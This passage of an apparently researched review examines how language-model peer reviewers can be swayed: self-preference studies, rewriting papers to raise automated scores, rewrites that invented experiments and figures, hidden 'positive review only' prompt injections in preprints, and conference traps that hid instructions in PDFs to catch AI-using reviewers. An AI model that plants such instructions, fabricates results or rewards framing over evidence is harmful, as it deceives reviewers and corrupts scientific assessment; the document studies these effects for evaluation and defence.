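*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), the largest study of real papers, initially seemed to find favouritism. It analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and classed a text as AI-assisted if that share was above 15%. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews rated human papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The gap was therefore 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers.

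Most of this extra kindness disappeared when they compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with both kinds of review, it fell to 0.10 points (p = 0.058). They then grouped papers by quality, using a human review set aside for the purpose, and found no statistically significant difference in any group. Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient toward weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-quality group and 2.2% of the highest.

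This explanation is plausible, but the data do not rule out a modest preference. The four groups contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers each, and a separate regression found significant extra leniency of about 0.5 points for papers of middling quality. Using a human review to measure quality also assumes that human reviewers are neutral about AI-sounding prose. If they dislike it, their reviews will understate the quality of those papers.

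Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers on its own. On ICLR 2025 submissions, it scored AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and other papers 1.62 points higher. But it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, so the papers that human reviewers scored lowest gained the most. Among accepted ICLR papers, the difference in gain between AI-assisted and other papers was −0.04 points, effectively zero.

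### Papers written entirely by a model

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in *LLM-REVal*, the most direct comparison between AI-written and human papers. They chose 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had DeepSeek models write a paper from each one's keywords. Another DeepSeek model acted as the reviewers and the area chair. To save time, the writing system predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them.

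| Measure | Human papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Head-to-head wins (8% were ties) | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted at a cutoff of 6 | 49% | 78% |

To find out whether the AI-written papers were better, Li, Gu and colleagues asked people to compare the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in favour of the AI-written paper, without telling them which paper was which. The readers preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. With two readers per pair, that is about 17 judgments against 10, too few to show a clear human preference. The pairs with the widest gaps are also those where the automated reviewer is most likely to be wrong, so little can be inferred from them about the other 85 pairs. Six of the 13 readers had never reviewed a paper, and three were co-authors of the study. On the other hand, the organisers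 had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers, which probably counted against them.

The predicted results are a more serious problem. A system that makes up its results can make every method look convincingly successful, while human authors have to report what their experiments found. The automated reviewer may therefore have rewarded attractive findings rather than AI-written prose. It should have given these papers low marks for soundness, but failing to detect invented results is a different fault from self-preference.

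Tests with other reviewers suggest that DeepSeek was not simply favouring its own text. On three of the topics, the DeepSeek reviewer scored the AI-written papers 0.26 points higher than the human ones. GPT-4o scored them 0.18 points higher, and a small Gemini model scored them 0.35 points higher. A reviewer's preference for its own text can't explain why Gemini favoured DeepSeek's papers more than DeepSeek did, but a general preference for AI-written text could, and so could the invented results.

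Li, Gu and colleagues favour an explanation based on style. Scores correlated with features such as vocabulary and rose when a model polished the prose of human papers. Human papers with more words such as "bias", "risk" and "attack" in their abstracts received lower scores, while AI-written papers with more of these words received higher ones. The AI-written abstracts kept a positive tone even on these subjects. Five per cent of the human papers were still below the cutoff after five rounds of revision, and one paper that kept scoring low had been accepted by ICLR in 2024.

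### GPT reviewers and GPT rewrites

Baumann and colleagues report a possible sign that language-model reviewers favour text from their own model family. After GPT models rewrote human papers, scores from GPT reviewers tended to rise more than those from Claude. They describe this difference as consistent with self-preference.

This is only suggestive, because no Claude model rewrote any of the papers. GPT reviewers may respond more strongly to polished prose, whoever polished it. If Claude rewrote the same papers, a family preference would raise Claude's scores more than GPT's. If GPT's scores again rose more, the better explanation would be that GPT reviewers respond more strongly to polished prose in general.

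### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models reviewed each of the 253 complete submissions on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Human experts then read the 79 papers with the highest average scores. GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left out unfavourable results.

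These averages show that models are not generous to all AI-written work, but they do not measure self-preference. GPT models contributed to 62.5% of the 48 accepted papers, compared with 33.3% each for Gemini and Claude. This could reflect how many authors used GPT, and Bianchi and colleagues do not break down the review scores by authoring model. A better test would check whether GPT-5 was less harsh, relative to the other two reviewers, on papers written with GPT. The papers and reviews are public, so others could run this test, although 27% of the accepted papers credit more than one model. Testing for a general preference for AI-written text would require human-written papers, which the conference did not have.

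### Preference leakage

Developers often train one model, called the student, on text generated by another, and the student can pick up the other model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025) shows that a judge related to the data-generating model then favours the student's answers. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for certain types of question, and especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

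Preference leakage makes it harder to know whether a reviewer is independent. Suppose a university trains an open model to write papers, using examples written by GPT, and then has GPT score the results. GPT may favour the open model's style even though the two models come from different organisations. Checking for this requires knowing where the training data came from, which developers do not always disclose.

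### When one model family writes and reviews

The effect of self-preference depends on how a research system uses the score. Like general leniency, a fixed bonus for a model's own text doesn't change which of that model's drafts is chosen in best-of-n selection. But the bonus matters when the system compares its papers with human ones or with a fixed cutoff. In the simulated conference, an average advantage of only 0.28 points came with an acceptance rate 29 percentage points higher, which is possible because many scores were close to the cutoff.

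If the preference is for predictable text, the reviewer will tend to choose the draft that reads most like the model's usual output, even when the same model wrote every draft. A draft could lose only because its argument is unusual.

Using a reviewer from a different model family than the writer should remove a preference for the writer's family, unless training data connects the two models. It would not remove a preference for AI-written text in general, which a panel of models from several companies could share. A developer who claims that a system's papers are better than human-written ones therefore needs human readers to confirm it, even if the automated reviewer comes from a different company.

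## Does a paper score higher when only its presentation changes?

A presentation-only revision rewrites a paper's text but keeps its methods, data and results. It uses only text that anyone can read, with no hidden instructions to the reviewing model. If the same automated reviewer scores both versions, any rise beyond review noise must come from the reviewer's preferences. Comparing AI-written papers with human-written ones can't isolate what a reviewer rewards, because the research differs too.

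Four studies from 2026 ran versions of this experiment. Baumann and colleagues had a model read an automated review of each paper and then rewrite the paper once. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) revised each paper for up to eight rounds, using each new review to guide the next revision. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the abstract. Hatzel and colleagues used their ten-round loop of reviewing and editing.

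| Study | What could change | Papers | Automated reviewers | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Text of the whole paper, once | 60 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.45 points out of 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | Framing, and the wording of technical sections | Over 500 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | +1.21 points out of 10; 75.1% of papers gained at least one point |
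| Li and colleagues | Abstract only | 100 | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini | +1.31 and +0.88 points out of 10, successful cases only |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Cosmetic edits only | 984 | Qwen3.6-35B | 36% of papers scored higher, 22% lower |

### What the headline figures measure

The +0.45 is the easiest of these results to interpret because it averages all papers, including those whose scores fell. Baumann and colleagues combined four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewers into 24 conditions, and the average rise was statistically significant in nearly all of them. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents.

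The much larger gains of +1.31 and +0.88 exclude every paper on which the method failed. Li and colleagues tested 80 rejected papers, half of them ICLR 2025 submissions and half AI-written papers from Agents4Science. They tried three kinds of new abstract for each paper: one that kept the original meaning, one written afresh from a summary of the paper, and one that exaggerated its claims. A paper counted as a success if its average score over eight reviews rose by a statistically significant amount. With the best of the three abstracts, about 38% of papers succeeded. If the other papers' scores did not change on average, the mean gain over all 80 would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.33 with GPT-5.4-mini, close to Baumann's result.

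Li and colleagues also report that more than 60% of papers had a higher average score, whether or not the increase was statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because if rewriting had no effect and no averages tied, the best of three new abstracts would still outscore the original for 75% of papers. The 38% is more convincing, since three tests at the 5% level should produce a false positive for at most 15% of papers.

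The remaining 20 papers had already appeared in the journal *Nature Communications*, and the effect on them was weaker. Gemini gave significantly higher scores to 20% of them, by an average of 0.66 points. GPT-5.4-mini did so for one paper (5%), which is no more than chance would produce. The abstract makes up about 1.5% of these longer articles, compared with 3.5% of the conference papers.

Hatzel and colleagues found that 36% of papers scored higher after editing in the strictest of their three settings, where the editing model could make only superficial changes. But when the reviewer repeatedly scored unedited papers, 27% had a higher score after ten rounds than at the start and 28% had a lower one, so review noise would produce most of the 36% without any editing. Editing increased the share of papers that rose by 9 percentage points and reduced the share that fell by 6. The effect size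 was 0.20, which is small by convention.

In a second setting, the instructions neither forbade nor encouraged changes of substance. They came largely from Baumann's study, without the parts that could lead to such changes. Scores rose for 31% of papers and fell for 25%, a difference that did not meet Hatzel's threshold for statistical significance. The third setting allowed the editing model to do anything that might get the paper accepted, including inventing results. Scores rose for about 36% of papers but fell for 28%, so this helped less than forbidding changes of substance. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the added material may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing much. The model mostly expanded the description of the methods.

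Differences in method explain part of the spread between the studies. Yang and colleagues reproduced several approaches on a subset of their own papers, with the same reviewers:

| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated revision of the abstract alone | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated revision of the whole paper, with a fixed set of edits | +0.90 | +0.55 |
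| Repeated revision of the whole paper, with edits chosen in response to each review | +1.53 | +1.02 |

A single rewrite raises the score about as much here as it did for Baumann. Most of the additional gain comes from rewriting the whole paper repeatedly and responding to the reviewer's comments.

### Framing and polish

Yang and colleagues divided their edits into those that changed how a reader would understand the paper's contribution and those that only tidied the prose or format. Their system kept a new version if the reviews improved enough, which happened in 30.8% of rounds. In rounds that included the two most successful kinds of reframing, it kept the new version 49.3% and 44.9% of the time. For edits to prose and format, the rates were 26.5% to 29.8%, slightly below the overall rate.

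These rates are correlations. The system chose its edits in response to the reviews and often made several in one round, so a kind of edit could look effective because of the other edits made with it or because of when the system used it. Testing one kind of edit at a time on randomly chosen papers would give firmer evidence.

The abstract-only study also supports this conclusion. Its reviewers marked soundness, presentation and contribution separately. When a new abstract succeeded, the marks for soundness and contribution rose more than the mark for presentation. A better-written abstract should mainly raise the presentation mark, since it adds no evidence that the experiments are sound.

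Li and colleagues also measured the abstracts' fluency by their perplexity under GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Abstracts written afresh were slightly less predictable than the originals, and the other two kinds showed no clear change. The higher scores therefore don't seem to come from smoother prose or a simple preference for predictable text, although text that is predictable to GPT-2 XL may not be predictable to the reviewers.

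### Praise is easier to raise than criticism is to remove

A score can rise because the reviewer finds more merits or fewer faults. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues had a model compare the reviews from each round with those of the original paper and rate the changes in praise and criticism, each from −10 to +10.

Praise increased in 86.1% of rounds. Criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in the other 31.6%, so attempts to answer objections often made them worse. In 18.4% of rounds, the reviewer became both more complimentary and more critical. Of the rounds in which the overall score rose, 15.8% also had harsher criticism.

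The comparison depends on the judging model. Yang and colleagues describe it as distinct from the three reviewers, but one of those reviewers was the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the judge on pairs of human reviews that rated the same ICLR paper at least three points apart. It correctly identified the more critical review in 93% to 96% of pairs and the one with more praise in 85% to 91%. Errors in judging criticism are therefore unlikely to explain the asymmetry, though reviews from successive rounds probably differ less than these pairs did.

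A simpler explanation is that new wording can make a result sound more important but can't supply a missing experiment. If so, the asymmetry is partly good news, because the reviewers still respond to evidence. The rounds in which scores and criticism rose together are more worrying, because they suggest that a reviewer can identify a paper's faults but give them too little weight in its score.

Yang and colleagues report that the gains levelled off at scores of around 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as tests on a single dataset. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. On the ICLR form they used, 5 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 marginally above it. Rewording could therefore make a clear rejection look borderline, but usually could not raise such a paper above the threshold.

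This ceiling protects a conference with a fixed cutoff better than it protects an AI research system. A system that keeps its highest-scoring draft will choose one that rewording has raised to a 5 over an honestly presented one that scores 4, whatever the cutoff. The ceiling might also depend on how long the search runs. Li and colleagues took one paper that their method had failed to improve significantly and gave the search about 17 times the usual budget. The score rose by about one point, after an earlier gain of half a point. Neither this one result nor eight rounds of revision can establish whether the ceiling would generally hold in a longer search.

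Papers that started with low scores gained the most. In the abstract-only study, scores rose significantly for more than half of the papers that the reviewer had clearly rejected, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline ones. Part of this difference may reflect bad luck in the original reviews. That objection doesn't apply to Hatzel and colleagues, who grouped papers by the conference's decision. They found that cosmetic editing raised the scores of 42% of rejected papers and lowered those of 19%, compared with 33% and 24% of accepted papers.

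### From 3 to 6 with the same results

Yang and colleagues follow one paper in detail. It proposes a way to measure how much information survives when software compresses data with many variables into a few, and it tests the measure on two datasets with five compression methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially gave the paper a 3, meaning reject, and listed five mildly worded strengths and six weaknesses. After the revisions, which left the datasets, methods and numerical results unchanged, it gave the paper a 6. The marks for soundness, presentation and contribution each rose from 2 to 3 out of 4.

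The reviewer repeated three of its six criticisms in milder form. It had said that two datasets were too few for a leading conference. The revised paper described the same datasets more favourably, and the new review repeated that description as a strength but still listed the narrow experiments as a weakness. The reviewer had also complained that the paper did not compare its measure with similar ones. The revision explained why one such comparison would be impractical, and the reviewer acknowledged this before repeating the complaint. The third criticism was that the theory was not rigorous enough. The revision restated an existing mathematical relationship as a formal proposition, and the reviewer then asked only for deeper analysis.

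The other three criticisms disappeared. They were that the paper lacked practical guidance, that it lacked an analysis of computing requirements, and that its new measure correlated so closely with an existing one that it might add nothing. The reviewer now praised the paper's practical usefulness. The reviewer's two new criticisms matched limitations stated in the revised paper, which fits the earlier finding that models tend to repeat the limitations authors disclose.

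Yang and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the revision resolved none of the six problems. The revised discussion included an analysis of computing cost, so the reviewer had a good reason to drop that complaint. Explaining why a comparison is missing also helps readers, provided the explanation is true.

These additions don't account for the whole change. The higher mark for contribution is hard to justify when the paper contributes the same measure and tests. The reviewer also repeated the paper's descriptions of itself. Once the text described the paper as the first to address a problem, the review did too. More confident wording is no evidence that a paper is the first, since that depends on what other papers have done.

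The case illustrates how a score can rise, but its three-point gain is well over twice the same reviewer's average of 1.24. The jump also looks larger than it is because the form only allows ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so moving from 3 to 6 takes two steps.

### Were the edits really cosmetic?

Any improvement in the research would mean that part of the gain was deserved. The four studies controlled this to very different degrees.

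Baumann and colleagues did the least to keep content fixed. Their rewriting model received the paper along with the reviewer's complaints, and its instructions did not rule out new content. They read five of the rewrites whose scores had risen by at least a point and found mostly stylistic changes. But one rewrite contained an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem that the original did not support. The +0.45 therefore reflects automatic rewriting in general, including some fabrication, and not only presentation. It still counts as gaming as defined here, since an invented result adds nothing to research quality.

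Yang and colleagues set much stricter limits on what could change. Their system could rewrite the introduction and other framing, and could rephrase the technical sections without altering the facts, but it could not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. To check that the science had stayed the same, three people compared 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original. They rated how well five aspects of the science were preserved, from 0 (materially different) to 2 (preserved).

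| Aspect | Average rating out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Experimental setup | 1.93 |
| Method | 1.87 |
| Core contribution | 1.63 |
| Results and evidence | 1.60 |
| Conclusions and main claims | 0.97 |

Only 20 of the 30 pairs met the threshold Yang and colleagues had set for preserved content. They argue that the low ratings fall mainly on framing and that the core science is intact. This is convincing for the methods and experiments. But the conclusions were rated 0.97, which means readers typically found them partly different, and conclusions are part of a paper's scientific content. The rating for results is also lower than one would expect for material the system was not allowed to edit.

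A paper does not deserve a higher score for drawing stronger conclusions from the same evidence. A careful reviewer should leave the score alone or lower it. The audit casts doubt on whether the edits changed only the presentation, but it gives no reason to think that the research improved.

The cosmetic setting of Hatzel and colleagues comes closest to changing only presentation. A second model call checked every proposed edit against a list of permitted types and blocked any that did not qualify. Most of the edits clarified or reorganised the text. The effect was also small in this setting, which fits the pattern that polish alone achieves little. However, the same Qwen model wrote the edits, checked them and reviewed the result, so there was no independent check that the edits were superficial.

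### Fresh reviews or lucky draws?

A method that tries many versions of a paper and keeps the highest-scoring one will partly select for lucky reviews. If the reported score comes from those same reviews, it will be too high even when the rewriting achieved nothing. Scoring the chosen version with a fresh set of reviews removes this problem.

Two of the studies avoid this bias because they don't select the version with the best score. Baumann and colleagues made one rewrite for each condition and counted every result. Hatzel and colleagues compared the score after the tenth round with the score at the start, even if an earlier round had scored higher. Li and colleagues did select the best abstract, using six reviews per candidate, but they report results from eight reviews per paper, which suggests that the results come from a separate set of reviews.

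Yang and colleagues kept the best version from up to eight rounds and do not state whether the final scores came from new reviews. If they did not, luck could have raised the scores, and the paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Repeated reviews of the same paper by Claude Sonnet 4 had a standard deviation of 0.28 points. Each version's score averaged three reviews, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.16. The best of eight equally good versions would on average score 1.42 standard deviations, or 0.23 points, above the mean. For the other two reviewers the figure is below 0.2 points. Luck can therefore explain only a small part of the gains, which were between 0.91 and 1.47 points.

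Yang and colleagues took papers they had revised for one model and had a different model review them. Scores rose by an average of 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 when the reviewer was the model the papers were revised for. The second model's reviews weren't used to choose the revised versions, so the 0.88-point gain can't come from picking versions that happened to score high.

That fall may have occurred because some of the original gain came from luck or from edits that suited one model's particular preferences. Self-preference could also have contributed, because the same model edited and reviewed each paper. When the editor and the reviewer came from different companies, the four reported gains were 0.13, 0.53, 0.67 and 0.93, an average of about 0.57. This average is the best estimate from the study of how much rewriting raises an unfamiliar reviewer's scores, and it is not far from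 Baumann's 0.45.

In the study by Li and colleagues, revised abstracts also raised scores with other models and other review instructions, though the success rate generally fell. The size of the gain among successes stayed about the same, but this means little because only papers with a clear rise counted as successes. The fall in the success rate better measures how much an author loses by not knowing which model will review the paper.

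### Older and newer models

The reviewers in these experiments were models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so the exact gains are unlikely to hold for later releases. There is slight evidence that newer reviewers are harder to influence. In Yang's experiments, revision raised scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than scores from Claude Sonnet 4, both in the main results and on papers revised for another model. Papers edited by GPT-5-mini gained 0.93 points with Sonnet 4 but only 0.13 with Sonnet 4.5. However, the models that rewrite papers are improving too. Baumann and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 produced larger gains than GPT-5.1 with every reviewer they tried, including GPT-5.4 itself. A conference that upgrades its reviewer can expect authors to upgrade their writing tools at about the same time.

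An automated reviewer can agree with human reviewers on ordinary papers and still be gamed. On 64 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025, the three reviewers in Yang's study reached correlations of 0.58 to 0.61 with the average human score. That is good for this field, although the models may have seen some of those papers in training. Yet the same reviewers raised their scores by about a point when papers were reworded. A feature such as confident framing may go along with quality in ordinary papers but stop doing so once authors add it to raise their scores.

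### Doesn't clearer writing deserve a higher score?

One could object that a better-written paper is a better paper, even though V as defined here leaves out clarity. Better writing can also justify a higher soundness score. If a reviewer doubted a method because it was badly explained, a clear explanation should remove the doubt, although the method hasn't changed.

Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can improve a manuscript's grammar and readability. But they object that these rewrites had no human oversight and were made to please the reviewer, and that authors who submit them risk plagiarism and misconduct. They add that the rewritten papers grew more alike, which would be a drawback even if each became clearer. These are good reasons to worry about automatic rewriting, but they don't show that any particular paper deserved its original score.

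Yang and colleagues answer the objection more directly. They accept that clarity can earn a better review, but argue that the changes they saw went beyond it. A paper with two datasets still has only two after its authors describe them better, yet the reviewers saw a stronger scientific contribution as well as better prose. Yang and colleagues also concede that readers can't tell clarification from manipulation by the text alone. The same edit can place a paper fairly among earlier work or overstate its novelty, depending on whether the new framing matches the science.

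Exaggerated abstracts are the strongest evidence against the objection. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of abstract, one of which inflated the paper's claims and did not have to reflect its content faithfully. It also raised scores, and when it did, the gain was about as large as with the other two kinds. An abstract that misdescribes a paper doesn't make the paper clearer, so these reviewers are at least partly rewarding the claims themselves.

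For the other rewrites, it is still uncertain how much of the gain clearer writing deserves, and human readers would have to settle that. Hatzel and colleagues say the best test would be to have people review both versions, but they consider this virtually impossible once the edits exist. The original reviewers can't repeat their work under the original conditions, but new readers could each review one version without knowing which it was. If different people's ratings of the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 140 papers with one reader per version would usually be enough to detect a half-point difference.

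Human reviewers may or may not be as easily swayed by presentation as models are. They devote more of their criticism to clarity than most models do, so they might reward clearer text even more. They might also fall for confident framing, which authors used long before language models existed. Baumann and colleagues argue that people are harder to game because a trick that works on one human reviewer does not carry over to the next, while a single rewriting method raised scores with every model they tested. This argument holds for individual quirks, but not for tastes that most researchers share. A clearer difference is that an author can test eight versions of a paper on a model and submit the one that scores highest, but cannot do this with a human reviewer.

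## What has happened at conferences that met or used AI reviewers?

Tuning a paper to a language model helps an author at a conference only if a model is used in reviewing. Nobody knows exactly how often that happens, because many conferences restrict AI use and reviewers who break the rules have reason to hide it. Software that detects AI-written text, traps that organisers set for reviewers, and anonymous surveys give very different estimates.

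### How many reviews come from a model?

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. ICLR publishes its reviews, so Pangram could run its classifier on all of them for the 2026 conference. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) puts the total at 75,800. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the classifier labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and more than half as involving at least some AI.

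False positives on human-written reviews can't explain a figure this large. Pangram ran the same classifier on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it labeled none of them fully AI-generated. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce only about eight false positives among 75,800 reviews.

The 2022 reviews are a poor test of whether detectors mislabel human-written reviews that a chatbot has polished, because nobody in 2022 used a chatbot that way. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite a study by Saha and colleagues that ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often labelled reviews as AI-written when a person had written them and a model had only polished the text. Yu et al. (2026), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, also found it difficult to identify AI-generated text in a single review. The 21% is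 therefore a reasonable estimate of how many reviews consist largely of a model's wording, but it is less certain how many reviewers let the model judge the paper.

Emi argues that many did, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. He reasons that if reviewers had used AI only to rephrase their own opinions, the average scores would have been the same. This assumes that reviewers who use AI would otherwise score papers like everyone else. They may already be more lenient or less expert, or they may have reviewed better papers. The higher scores are consistent with the leniency of many models, but they do not show that a model chose them.

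ICLR 2026 allowed AI assistance if reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. For 2027, ICLR requires reviewers to file an initial report written without AI. A final review that differs substantially from that report counts as misrepresentation, for which the organisers may reject all the reviewer's own papers.

### Hidden requests for praise

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) identified 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) that contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for a favourable review. Most were in computer science, and their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. This technique is called prompt injection, and controlled experiments have found that it can change what an automated reviewer writes and how it scores a paper.

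One author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the practice as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. But an author who only wanted to catch such reviewers could have asked the model to put a harmless marker in the review. A request for praise exposes a reviewer only if someone notices it, and until then it benefits the author. A co-author of another of the papers, at KAIST in South Korea, called the instruction inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from ICML 2025.

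ICML's organisers rejected the defence too. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they called a hidden request for a favourable review scientific misconduct, even though their reviewers were not supposed to use AI. They compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. The statement allowed hidden text meant only to detect AI use, and the next year's organisers used such text themselves.

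### How ICML 2026 caught reviewers using AI

ICML 2026 had two policies for reviewers. The conservative policy banned language models altogether. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. No reviewer who had asked for the permissive policy had to follow the conservative one.

The organisers hid instructions in the PDFs they sent to reviewers, telling any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. A person checked every review that contained both. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban.

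Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the method caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections applied to reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review others' papers in return for submitting their own.

In the first version of this announcement, Agarwal and colleagues linked the 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. A correction on 26 March reduced this to 398 because the other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers of active submissions. The organisers therefore caught 506 people and rejected the submissions of 398 of them. Some of the 398 evidently had more than one paper rejected.

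The method detects only careless use, in which a reviewer gives the whole PDF to a model and copies the answer. It fails if the reviewer removes the instruction, rewrites the text or uses a model that ignores the instruction. In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The method was also publicly known for almost the whole reviewing period. The 795 reviews are about 1.5% of those written under the ban, and other evidence points to much wider use.

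In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of responding reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of reviews and estimated that only 52.2% of those on papers under the ban were entirely human-written. The other 47.8% includes lightly edited text, and the ban exempted ordinary grammar checkers, so some of those reviews may have broken no rule. The survey may undercount violations, since reviewers may not admit to them even anonymously and it excluded everyone the organisers had caught.

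### Objections to the traps

The machine learning researcher Ben Recht called the exercise absurd in argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. The policies rested partly on a survey that only 74 of 500 people answered, and he expects reviewers to start removing the hidden text before they use a chatbot. He objects more fundamentally that acceptance at these conferences is already close to random, and that more rules make reviewing more mechanical and so better suited to machines. Some of his figures are wrong. He writes of rejecting 800 papers out of 33,000, but 795 was the number of flagged reviews, and ICML received 24,661 submissions.

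Recht is right that the trap is easy to evade once people know about it. This does not make the 2026 penalties unfair to the reviewers, who had agreed to the ban and were very unlikely to be flagged by mistake. It is less clear whether the penalties were fair to the reviewers' co-authors, whose papers were rejected because one author broke a reviewing rule, not because of their quality.

NeurIPS 2026 also hid instructions in papers, to enforce a ban on uploading them to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, noticed the hidden text in one of his assigned papers and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors were trying to cheat. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper. Auer worries that other reviewers made the same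 mistake and never realised. The NeurIPS committee says it has told reviewers who report the text not to penalise the paper.

Auer also objects that setting traps treats reviewers as suspects and damages trust. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replies that researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of receiving reviews pasted from AI tools. Neither offers a measurement of trust.

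### A randomised test of AI assistance

ICML's two policies also allowed an experiment. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to the permissive policy, moved a random 10% to the conservative policy, and compared their outcomes with those of the rest.

| Outcome | AI banned (1,686 papers) | Limited AI use allowed (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
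| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' standardised rating of the reviews, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The policy made no detectable difference to scores or decisions. The 95% interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from about −2 to +3 percentage points, so a large average effect is unlikely. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed about half of the difference in ratings. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022 found that people rated reviews higher when researchers had padded them without adding useful information.

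A second comparison randomised reviewers instead of papers. Kim and colleagues assigned 1,008 willing reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy, then looked at 940 papers that both groups had reviewed. Average scores differed by 0.002 points (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071). Area chairs saw no difference in quality this time, although the permissive group's reviews were again slightly longer.

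Both comparisons measure the effect of a policy, and many reviewers did not follow theirs. Papers in the permissive group could also have reviewers who were under the ban. Kim and colleagues point out that the ban did reduce AI use, so non-compliance alone can't explain the near-zero effects. But among the randomised reviewers, Pangram classed 48.2% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, so the policy changed AI involvement in only about 13 reviews out of 100. If it affected scores only through those reviews, an average difference of 0.07 points, the upper end of the interval, would correspond to about half a point for each of them.

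The survey suggests a much larger difference in AI use, with 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy saying they had used a language model, compared with the 22.5% under the ban. With these figures, the same calculation gives a maximum effect of only about 0.1 points per affected review. But many of these reviewers had chosen their policy, and only about 7% of all reviewers took the survey. The experiment is good evidence that allowing limited AI help did not noticeably change decisions at ICML, but weaker evidence that AI use itself has no effect on a reviewer's score.

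The permissive policy also did not let a model replace the reviewer. Of the reviewers under that policy who answered the survey, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as having the model suggest criticisms (24.2%), draft an outline or part of the review (16.2%) or identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Many blamed their workload or were unsure what the policy allowed. One respondent said a model had sometimes influenced their final judgment. These uses bring the experiment somewhat closer to a test of AI judgment, but most respondents did not report any.

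Area chairs had no specific guidance on AI, and 75 of the 160 who responded had used a language model. Of the 72 who described how they used it, nearly half had used it to combine the reviewers' opinions. A ban on AI for reviewers therefore doesn't keep language models out of the decision process.

The experiment also did not involve papers tuned to please an AI reviewer. Its averages cover thousands of ordinary submissions, so a benefit to a few tuned papers might not show up in them. If tuned papers were accepted in place of untuned ones, the acceptance rate would not change.

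### Official AI reviews at AAAI

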